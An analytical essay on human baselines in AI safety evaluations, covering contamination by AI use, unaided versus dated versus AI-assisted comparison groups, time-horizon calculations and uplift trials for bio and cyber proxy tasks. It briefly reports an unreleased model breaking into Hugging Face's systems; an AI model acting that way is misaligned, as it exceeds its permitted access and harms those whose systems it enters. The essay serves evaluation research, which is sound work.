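# Human baselines when the humans use AI: hidden assistance, the choice of comparison group, and how quickly baselines age

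## What human baselines are and how safety evaluations use them

A human baseline is a record of how people scored, or how long they took, on the tasks that an evaluator gives to an AI model. Developers and outside testers collect baselines because a model's score is hard to interpret alone. A model that solves 60% of a set of biology problems could be well behind a competent biologist or well ahead of one. In safety work, the comparison helps people judge whether a model can do something dangerous that until now took people years of training.

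For the biology benchmark *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) hired biologists to design short DNA fragments that a laboratory could order from a commercial supplier and join into a longer sequence. People recruited to provide a human comparison like this are called *baseliners*. Each had at most five hours, earned $200 for a finished task and was told not to use AI. Their twelve scores averaged 0.33 out of 1, which appears as a dashed line on the chart of model results. All eight AI models beat the median baseliner, so nobody can cite this test as evidence that the models lack the skill. If the models had scored lower than the baseliners, a developer could have cited the result as reassurance. Both interpretations depend on how those twelve people did the task, including whether they followed the instruction not to use AI.

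### From a proxy task to a claim of inability

Evaluators cannot ask a model to build a weapon, so they set a *proxy task*, a safe or partial task that stands in for the dangerous one. In biosecurity, one proxy is joining DNA fragments, a routine laboratory technique that someone could also use to assemble a hazardous sequence ordered in harmless-looking pieces. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system.

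An *inability argument* uses a model's poor performance on proxy tasks to conclude that the model is safe in some respect, because it cannot do what the harm would require. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early catalogue of the arguments a developer might make, breaks the reasoning into steps. Developers first list the strategies by which a model, or a person using it, could cause a catastrophe. A red team (people who play the attacker) then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies could also do. The model has to fail these tasks even after extra training on worked demonstrations, since ordinary prompting may not bring out everything it can do. It also has to keep failing throughout its deployment, as users discover better ways to prompt and equip it. And the red team has to be roughly as good as real attackers at finding routes to harm. Failure shows that a model lacks a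 skill only if every step holds, so inability is harder to establish than ability, which a single success can show.

Safety evaluations use human performance to decide what counts as failing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from cybersecurity, in which a technical non-expert with the model's help could find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. To test for this, the developer needs to know what a non-expert and an apprentice would each score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges while "relying solely on internet search". The developer can then make a concrete claim, for instance that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. Treating the challenges as a proxy for real attacks, the developer infers that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice,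 and therefore that this route to harm poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the easiest routes to harm first, because they think a model that is useless for simple attacks is unlikely to be much help with hard ones.

Their example uses people near the bottom of the skill range. A novice baseline helps test whether a model could give amateurs a skill they lack, while an expert baseline helps test whether it could replace a scarce specialist. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consider experts the most informative comparison in many cases, but note that "expert" can be interpreted in many ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own biologists, whom they chose partly for having two years of Python programming experience, and expect that other kinds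 of expert would score differently.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments early and move away from them once models crossed dangerous thresholds. That has partly happened. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report a developer publishes alongside a model), Anthropic assumes that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and relies on safeguards rather than on inability. For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues that the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need. The evidence for this comes largely from experts who worked with the model and judged its help, supplemented by fixed tests.

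### A score to beat and a control group

The simplest use of human data is as a score to beat. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Anthropic calls a result notable once the model matches the expert baseliners' average score of 0.221. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On an RNA design exercise run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic sets two thresholds, the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the best participant's score. The model passed the lower threshold.

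Passing a baseline like this is rarely conclusive. Anthropic treats the RNA result as an early indicator, necessary but not sufficient for dangerous design ability. The company no longer gives much weight to automated tests of AI research skill, on which recent models have passed the highest human scores, and it did not run them on this model. A human baseline is most useful while models still score below it, which is also when a developer is most likely to use it to argue that a model lacks a capability.

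People can also serve as a control group. An uplift study measures how much better people do with an AI model than without it by comparing a group that has the model with one that does not. In a trial summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other group had those plus a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Such a trial measures the gap between the groups, so a control participant who secretly uses a chatbot distorts the comparison.

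### A completion time that rates a task

Evaluators can also use human data to rate how hard a task is. Kwa, West and colleagues developed the best-known method for this at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously, and described it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They measure a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

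METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours. For most tasks, Kwa and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to slow workers than the ordinary average does. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, and on the two suites with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks that had no human baseline, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

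Next the model attempts each task, about eight times in the original study, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to the model's results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, while *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). A model with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 should succeed 80% of the time on a 15-minute task and 20% of the time on a four-hour task. Real models are close to this, since Kwa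 and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between roughly 0.8 and 1.

By this measure OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures. Lately a shortage of long tasks has limited these measurements. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks rated at eight human hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

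Because tasks are measured by how long people take to do them, it matters which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues checked this on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project.

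### The four parts of a baseline

A human baseline depends on who the people were, which tools they had, what incentives they worked under, and when they did the work. The contractors and maintainers show how much the choice of people alone can change a result. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would more naturally design DNA fragments with a dedicated web tool, or by hand, than by writing code, so their set-up may have held the baseliners back. They also raise a doubt about effort, because the biologists' pay depended only on "reasonable effort", and they suspect that feedback on the early tasks would have raised scores on the later ones.

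McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what motivated them, and the time and resources they had, but their criteria don't include the year. They also recommend human performance as a more static comparison than the latest models' scores. The recorded score is static, but what people with the same qualifications can do a few years later is less so. Their sample wording for a good report lets participants use the whole internet but not AI assistance, a distinction few people would have thought to make in 2018. Dyno Therapeutics began testing people on its RNA exercise that year, so a percentile based on the pool of people tested since then has no single date.

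AI can undermine a baseline in two ways that are easily confused. The first is *contamination*, which is AI use by baseliners or control participants that the study forbade or did not record. An evaluator then believes that a score belongs to people working alone when a chatbot produced some of the answers. This is a failure of data collection that a more careful study could in principle avoid.

The other is a change in the *reference population*, the group of people whose performance a baseline is meant to represent. This problem arises even when no baseliner breaks the rules. If most programmers or biologists now consult an AI model in their ordinary work, a baseline from people who used no AI describes conditions under which few of them still work. Evaluators then have to choose whether to compare a model with people who use AI or people who don't. Screen recording may catch a baseliner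 who cheats, but it doesn't help with that choice.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for its November 2026 model. Teams used the model in two scientific planning exercises. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. These are participants' own guesses, which are weaker evidence than a measured difference between groups. If they are even roughly right, a baseline from similar people working without AI for 16 hours would consist mostly of failures.

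There are three main positions on what group of people a model should be compared with. An *unaided baseline* comes from people who use no AI model, though they may use the internet and ordinary software. A *dated baseline* stays tied to the tools or working practice of a stated past year, even as tools improve. An *AI-assisted baseline* comes from people who may use AI tools, which the evaluator names.

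## The case for measuring people who work without AI

An unaided baseline lets evaluators compare models released years apart. Kwa and colleagues used one set of human completion times to rate both o3 and GPT-2, a 2019 model with a 50% time horizon of two seconds. If the baseliners had used the best AI model available, their times would have depended on when METR hired them. A chart of six years' progress would then have mixed improvement in the models with improvement in the baseliners' tools.

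The time-horizon formula shows how large that distortion could be. A model's predicted success rate depends on log *h* − log *t*, where *h* is its horizon and *t* is the human time for the task. Suppose AI help divides every human time by the same factor *k*, while the model's own successes and failures stay as they were. The curve fits those results only if the horizon shrinks by *k* too:

$$\log\frac{h}{k} - \log\frac{t}{k} = \log h - \log t$$

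If baseliners worked twice as fast, o3's time horizon would fall from 110 minutes to 55, even though it had solved the same tasks. If AI tools doubled people's speed every seven months and METR kept timing people again, the best models would appear to make no progress. In practice, AI tools speed up some tasks far more than others, so new timings would also change which tasks count as hard.

Fixed scores can stay in use in the same way. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested expert biologists on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and reported that a score of 31% beats the median expert. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still uses that figure as its human reference, and every model it covers scored between 48.3% and 61%. Nobody had to recruit and pay a new group of pathogen specialists. The comparison is loose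 because each expert answered only questions in their own field, but this limitation applies equally to every model.

METR's unit is not based entirely on people working without AI. METR let people use AI tools on the seven RE-Bench tasks among its original 170. RE-Bench is a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A model has to reach the average human score on these tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that AI help may have raised that score.

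### Independence from the models under test

When a baseliner consults the model under test, the evaluator is partly comparing the model with itself. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business users, had two people attempt each task and let both use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The automated agent they were compared with also ran on Opus 4.8. Human and agent scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across the tasks. This may only mean that hard tasks are hard for everyone, but it may also mean that both sides relied on the same model, and the study's design gives no way to tell.

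*FactoryBench* (2026), a set of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, controlled AI use more carefully. In the human test it reported in May, a robotics expert spent two working days building tools and using them to answer 60 questions. The expert could use any analysis software and accept ordinary coding help while writing a small Python toolkit, but could not ask a language model to produce, check or revise an answer. The justification for allowing coding help is that the toolkit is plain code, which gives the same output whoever runs it, so no language model contributed to any answer.

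The expert scored 0.962 on questions about what a machine was doing and 0.980 on questions about how it would react to an event. The best model scored 0.712 and 0.662. On ten questions about what would have happened under different conditions, the expert scored only 0.625, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, did slightly better.

The *FactoryBench* argument works for scores but less well for effort, because an assistant that wrote much of the toolkit would have saved the expert time. Two days would then be how long an expert took with AI, and the same expert without it might have needed a week or settled for cruder tools. A rule like this suits a test that records only whether the answers are right, but on METR's tasks, which measure completion time, it would allow AI help to affect the baseline.

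### People who could not do the task alone

Many safety arguments concern someone who lacks a skill and might get it from a model. To measure what the model contributes, an evaluator has to know how far that person gets without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also choose among leading models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. People with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

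Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts working without AI on four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat those experts on three of them. For this kind of threat, the comparison is relevant even if experts with AI are still ahead of the novices, because growing a virus does not become harder when virologists get better software. If experts could do the dangerous work before they had AI, a novice who reaches their unaided level has enough skill to do it too. What experts can now do with AI matters for other questions, such as how well they could defend against an attack.

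This is the strongest reason for an unaided baseline, and it holds however most people work, but it assumes that the test questions are a fair proxy for the dangerous work. It also applies better to AI as a whole than to any one new model. Liu and colleagues want precise human baselines so that readers can judge what a new model adds to the status quo. By 2026 the status quo included many older models, so a comparison with a control group without AI shows what AI in general adds and will usually overstate what the newest model adds.

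### How evaluators write the rule

METR prohibited AI tools in its instructions for HCAST, the collection of software tasks that supplies more than half of the tasks behind its time horizons. Baseliners connected to METR's server and could use their normal code editor, but not GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. METR also ruled out the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and any online service that required people to sign up. Baseliners could always search the internet, including the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, even where a task's own instructions forbade internet use. The instructions specified that ChatGPT counted as an AI tool and Google did not.

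METR based its rules on the principle that a tool must not solve the task for the person. It therefore allowed linters, which flag likely mistakes in code, but excluded Wolfram Alpha, even though it is not a chatbot. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which they found that a baseliner had used a forbidden AI tool.

The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. Banning both makes sense if the aim is to find out what one specialist can do with reference material, since a good chatbot is more like a knowledgeable colleague than a textbook. Banning colleagues also stops them from passing on a chatbot's answer.

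For ABC-Bench, published in June 2026, Liu and colleagues sought biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and at least a year of work in molecular biology or cloning. They banned AI use and checked compliance by using screenshots and comparing submissions with model answers. The DNA fragment exercise was one of three tasks, each with a $200 fee and a five-hour limit. The biologists spent a total of 175 hours on the three tasks.

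| Task | Baseliners | Mean baseliner score | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The tested models also beat the median expert on the other two tasks, but the Screening Evasion result covers only four of the eight models because the other four refused all or nearly all attempts.

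The median was also easy to beat, at least on Fragment Design. Three models, the best of which scored 0.75, ranked above only seven of the twelve biologists in the baseline. The other five must therefore have scored about 0.75 or more, and since the average was 0.33, the seven must have scored close to zero. Some of the failures came from errors in program logic rather than biology, which a coding assistant would probably have caught. Banning AI kept the baseline independent of the models, but it also meant that the biology test partly measured how well people could write Python without help.

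### Where AI help begins

None of these rules is as clear as it sounds, because AI is now built into tools that the rules allow. The simplest example is autocomplete. Code editors have long completed variable names from a list, which no evaluator would object to. Copilot uses a language model to complete whole functions, and the programmer accepts its suggestions in much the same way. METR's instructions explained how to connect VS Code and PyCharm, two popular editors that now offer language-model completion. A baseliner who opens their usual editor may therefore break the rule without meaning to.

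Linters are changing in the same way. A traditional linter checks code against fixed rules and reports violations. Newer extensions can pass that report to a language model and offer a complete fix. Under METR's principle, the report is acceptable but the fix probably isn't, even though the same extension may provide both.

Search has changed most. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a Google search returned mainly links and short extracts. In 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links for many searches. In 2025 it added AI Mode, which lets users converse with a model inside the search page. Someone who follows METR's wording exactly can therefore get more help each year, as search has gone from a list of pages to a written answer to a chatbot that takes follow-up questions. The distinction between Google and ChatGPT was sensible when METR drew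 it, but it relies on product names, and the two products have since become more alike.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by telling their control group to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. This is a good fix, but it only covers Google's summaries, and someone has to revise it whenever Google rearranges the page. The linked pages can also contain AI-written text, such as a forum answer pasted from a chatbot, and the reader usually can't tell. Such an answer helps less than a chatbot would, because it was written for another person's question, and METR keeps most of its tasks private so that no ready-made solution should be online. But much of a long software task consists of ordinary obstacles, such as an obscure error message, and an AI-written forum answer may be enough to get a baseliner past them.

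A ban on "language models" is more precise than a ban on "AI tools", but it is hard to take literally. Google has used a language model to interpret search queries since 2019, so a strict reading would have ruled out ordinary search before chatbots were common. Evaluators object to a model doing the part of the work they want to measure, and that part differs from test to test. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares models with experts on judgement in machine-learning research, 24 researchers could use Opus 4.8 to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This is a reasonable rule for a test of research judgement, but it would invalidate a test of programming.

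Terminology has also become imprecise. *AppSci-Bench* presents its human comparison as a response to the shortage of "non-AI baselines", although its participants had Claude Code. A reader who saw only the label would assume they had worked without AI.

Better reporting is part of the answer. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report any important differences between the human test and the one the model took. Saying only that participants used no AI would not meet this request, because a reader in 2028 would also need to know which editor they had, which search features were switched off, and in what month they did the work.

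### Whether the baseline has to be typical

The main objection to unaided baselines is that few practitioners still work without AI. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR questions the size of that effect because people judge their own productivity poorly. But even a much smaller effect would be unlikely if most workers did not use AI.

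Liu and colleagues come close to making the objection themselves when they write that a more informative test would let people use the tools and workflows typical of their practice. They had DNA design software in mind, but many biologists now typically use a chatbot too, so following the recommendation literally would mean lifting the ban. *FactoryBench* is likewise meant to measure what a competent engineer can do with "normal instrumentation", but it excludes a tool that many engineers would regard as normal.

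Defenders of the unaided baseline can reply that a unit of measurement has to be fixed, not typical. Engineers still rate motors in horsepower, although hardly anyone ploughs with horses. An "eight-hour task" can likewise label a level of difficulty, even if a programmer with AI would finish it in a few hours.

I think this reply succeeds for the purpose of tracking models over time.

An unaided baseline is less useful for claims about people. Beating the unaided median on ABC-Bench does not show that a model beats working biologists, and a developer who claimed it did would be treating a unit of measurement as a description of the profession.

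The reply also assumes that evaluators can keep applying the unit to new tasks. Physics defines horsepower, so engineers can rate a new motor without comparing it to a horse, but measuring a new software task in unaided hours requires a skilled person willing to work without AI. METR has already had trouble recruiting such developers. In the January 2026 version of its task collection, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the newest models. The people estimating them increasingly have to guess how long the work would take without AI, when they no longer do it that way themselves.

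## The case for fixing the baseline to the tools of a past year

Evaluators can also keep a comparison steady by tying the baseline to a past year. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the capabilities OpenAI considers dangerous and what the company must do once a model has them.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it helps novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough for them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". It may release a High model only with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also uses 2021 as a reference point when deciding which risks to track. One condition for tracking a risk is that nobody could already cause the harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI.

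For AI research, OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline year. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have, compared with how they worked in 2024. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of Critical is a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

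A 2021 baseline is close to one without AI, because 2021 was the last full year before ChatGPT, although GPT-3 and a preview of GitHub Copilot already existed. OpenAI's 2024 baseline includes AI help, because its researchers had GPT-4 and coding assistants by then. Only help beyond that year's level therefore counts towards the threshold, whereas all AI help would count against an unaided baseline.

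Anthropic has used a span of years instead, which reduces the effect of any one unusually fast or slow year. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework, compared the speed of AI research with progress from 2018 to 2024.

Under OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, but the threshold doesn't give a date for "existing." If last year's model already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists and that the new model has removed nothing, a dispute that a fixed date would settle.

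### Small gains that add up

The main argument for a fixed date is that small increases can add up to a large one without any single release standing out. Suppose 30% of novices can complete a harmless proxy for a dangerous task without AI, and each of five model releases raises that by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate by more than 10 points.

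| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over previous release | Gain over fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 30% | – | – |
| First | 35% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second | 40% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third | 45% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Fourth | 50% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Fifth | 55% | 5 points | 25 points |

If the developer compares each model with the one before, all five pass, even though novices end up 25 points above the original 30%, but if it compares each model with that original figure, the third release exceeds the limit. Small gains can add up this way without any bad faith. They can also come from different companies, since several developers could each add 5 points to the best model already on the market.

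Speedups accumulate in the same way. If each generation of models takes 20% less time to build than the last, no single step looks dramatic, but eight steps cut the build time to about 17% of the original. At that rate, 20 weeks would become less than three and a half, which is below OpenAI's mark of one-fifth.

Small steps are also much harder to measure than their total. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

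$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

A developer would need nearly 1,400 people in each group to detect the first step, from 30% to 35%, and about 58 in each group to detect the whole change, from 30% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues had 57 participants in their entire study of novices. A developer running trials of a realistic size could therefore compare each of the five models with its predecessor and honestly report no significant difference every time.

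Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI measures each model's effect from the same starting point. In December 2025 it judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High for AI self-improvement, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported the same conclusion about three newer models in July 2026. That November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model that OpenAI released externally at that level.

A comparison with current practice would have been much harder to fail. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI figures that Gear Live (2026) reported, the company's AI agents were logging about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a person worked. Agent-workdays measure activity, and three of them may be worth far less than three days from a good engineer. Still, to fail a comparison with that way of working, a new model would have to add another assistant's worth of help to what the researchers already had.

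Fixing the baseline to a past year doesn't determine how much help is too much. A critic observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the example above, the 10-point limit matters as much as the fixed 30%, and OpenAI's definition has no equivalent number.

The fixed comparison also becomes less informative once models have crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models", and did the same with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. The label still means that OpenAI needs safeguards, but OpenAI can't use it to tell whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last. That difference matters to anyone who thinks developers should be responsible only for the risk they add.

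### Whether OpenAI will keep the dates

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and there were early signs that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't mention the 2021 or 2024 baselines.

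The thresholds in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appear to have still been in force in November, with their future undecided. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and linked to the 2025 version. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants before large training runs. The GPT-6.2 system card, whose main findings Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, uses the same three categories and two levels as the 2025 version.

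OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also uses the 2021 wording in its middle tier for chemical and biological risk. Rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* would not by itself remove the date from this document. The tier below is undated and covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", a baseline that gets harder to beat as search engines add AI. The loss-of-control tiers, which include AI self-improvement, are also undated and compare models with expert humans.

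How OpenAI handles the dates matters because moving a baseline to a later date excludes the gains made before it. If the developer in the example reset its baseline after the fifth release, the new starting point would be 55%, and two more releases could add 5 points each without exceeding the limit. A developer may have good reasons to choose a later year, such as a lack of usable data from the earlier one. But it should then report the gain up to the change, or readers will see only the gain after it.

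### Why nobody can rerun 2021

Fixing the baseline to a past year is difficult because evaluators can't recruit people from that year. Search results and web pages now contain AI-written text, and people have changed too. A biology student who has spent three years asking a chatbot why her experiments failed will remember many of the answers when an evaluator takes it away. She may also be worse than a student of 2021 at finding answers in the scientific literature, because she has had less practice. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

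Some changes since 2021 have nothing to do with AI, and researchers who compare carelessly would attribute their effects to the model. Suppose better laboratory kits and instructional videos would by themselves have raised novices' success rate from 30% to 38%. If people using a new model and everything else available in 2026 reach 55%, 8 points of the 25-point gain are due to the kits and videos. A clean test would give both groups the tools of 2021 and only one group the model, but that again requires having those tools.

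One substitute is to use results that people recorded at the time. Only these scores come from the right conditions, and a participant in 2021 could not have consulted a chatbot that was released later. Dyno Therapeutics, for example, might be able to compute a baseline from only the earliest participants in its RNA exercise, if it kept the dates, though the sample would be small.

Evaluators who use archived results are limited to the tasks people attempted at the time. Researchers wrote most current safety tests after 2021, with language models in mind, so no human results from 2021 exist for them. Older tests with good human scores are often too easy for today's models, or have been online long enough for the answers to be in the models' training data. Evaluators also can't go back to ask how hard the participants tried, or recruit more people from that time.

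Past records work much better for the 2024 baseline, at least for measuring speed. OpenAI knows when it started and finished its models that year, so it can compare calendar time without recruiting anyone. But faster progress could also come from more computing power or staff, and someone has to decide which later improvement is as large as the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI calls the measure a lagging indicator. It requires the faster pace to last several months, so the model will already have been speeding up research by the time the measure detects it.

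Evaluators can also block AI services on the network, as the organisers of one laboratory trial did. They can then recruit as many people as they can afford and test them on current tasks. They could also replace the live web with offline copies of Wikipedia and scientific journals from 2021. But participants would have no working search engine from the period, because only Google could restore its 2021 version, and they would lose the forums, videos and obscure web pages that a determined person might have used. OpenAI's wording assumes *unlimited* access to 2021 tools, so a small archive would make the control group too weak and the model's help look too large. Blocking only chatbots would make the control group too strong and the model's help look too small, because participants would still have today's web. Neither method removes what participants have already learned from AI.

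The AI tools are probably the easiest part of a 2024 baseline to recreate. OpenAI could give researchers the models it had that year, and outside evaluators could use open-weight models from 2024, which anyone with a copy can still run. But the researchers would have two years of practice at delegating work to AI that no one had in 2024.

The easiest substitute for a measured baseline is to ask experts what a novice could have done in 2021. They can estimate results for tasks that are too long or too dangerous to run, and they can allow for changes in tools and people. But experts who now use AI every day have to remember how hard the work was without it. If they overestimate what novices could do in 2021, a new model will seem to add little. No later experiment can correct their estimates, because the conditions they are describing no longer exist.

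In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says that experts already inform its decisions about the High threshold, and concedes that these decisions rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon. It therefore adds safeguards early. Relying on expert judgement is sensible when it leads to more caution, but the same judgement would be weak support for a claim that a model is safe.

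Of the three, a trial with blocked AI services is probably the best available stand-in for novices in 2021, because chatbots are the largest change since then in the tools novices use. So in practice, the dated baseline in biology is an unaided baseline measured today, with an uncertain correction for everything else that has changed. Help from earlier models still counts, which is the dated baseline's main advantage.

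A developer could avoid much of this trouble by measuring people in the same year the baseline refers to. For a 2026 baseline, it would test novices and experts now on tasks it keeps private, and store their scores with a full list of the tools and models they used. It would still have to guess which tasks will matter later. If the stored tasks are too easy for models by 2028, evaluators will need harder ones and will have no 2026 scores for them.

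## The case for measuring people who work with AI

Anyone who wants to misuse a new AI model in 2026 already has older ones. If the developer withholds the new model, that person will use last year's chatbot or a free model on a rented server rather than work without AI. Similarly, a programmer deciding whether to pay for a new model compares it with the one they already use. Supporters of AI-assisted baselines think evaluators should make this comparison too, because an unaided baseline measures people working without AI, and no decision about releasing a new model can bring those conditions back.

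There is stronger evidence that attackers use AI than there is about how many of them do. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* cites industry reports describing the first real cases of misuse and models that can help find weaknesses and write code to exploit them. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the study, a 157-participant trial, because nobody knew how much this help benefits attackers below expert level.

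An evaluator who wants a control group without AI now has to recreate an earlier version of the internet. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's phrase "2023 level online resources" for such a group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that a control group always has some technology, so studies of Copilot measured what Copilot added to autocomplete. Paskov and colleagues conclude that a comparison with an outdated baseline may no longer reflect realistic conditions.

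### The marginal-risk argument

This reasoning comes from a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Some researchers had warned that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that the same information was already on the internet. They proposed assessing *marginal risk*, the risk that open models add to that from existing technology, closed models or another stated reference point. The idea had appeared shortly before in a policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

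Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the risk of open models has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, shows what risk open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of them were incomplete.

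The method can strengthen or weaken the case for releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and needed much less skill than with Photoshop.

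A simple identity shows why the argument matters for human baselines. Let *S* be the share of people who succeed at a task with a given set of tools:

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{no AI}} = (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{existing}}) + (S_{\text{existing}} - S_{\text{no AI}})$$

A developer deciding whether to release a model controls only the gain it adds over models already available. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a proxy task without AI, 45% can with existing models, and 50% can with the new one. A trial whose control group has no AI would show a gain of 30 percentage points, but withholding the new model would prevent only 5 of those points.

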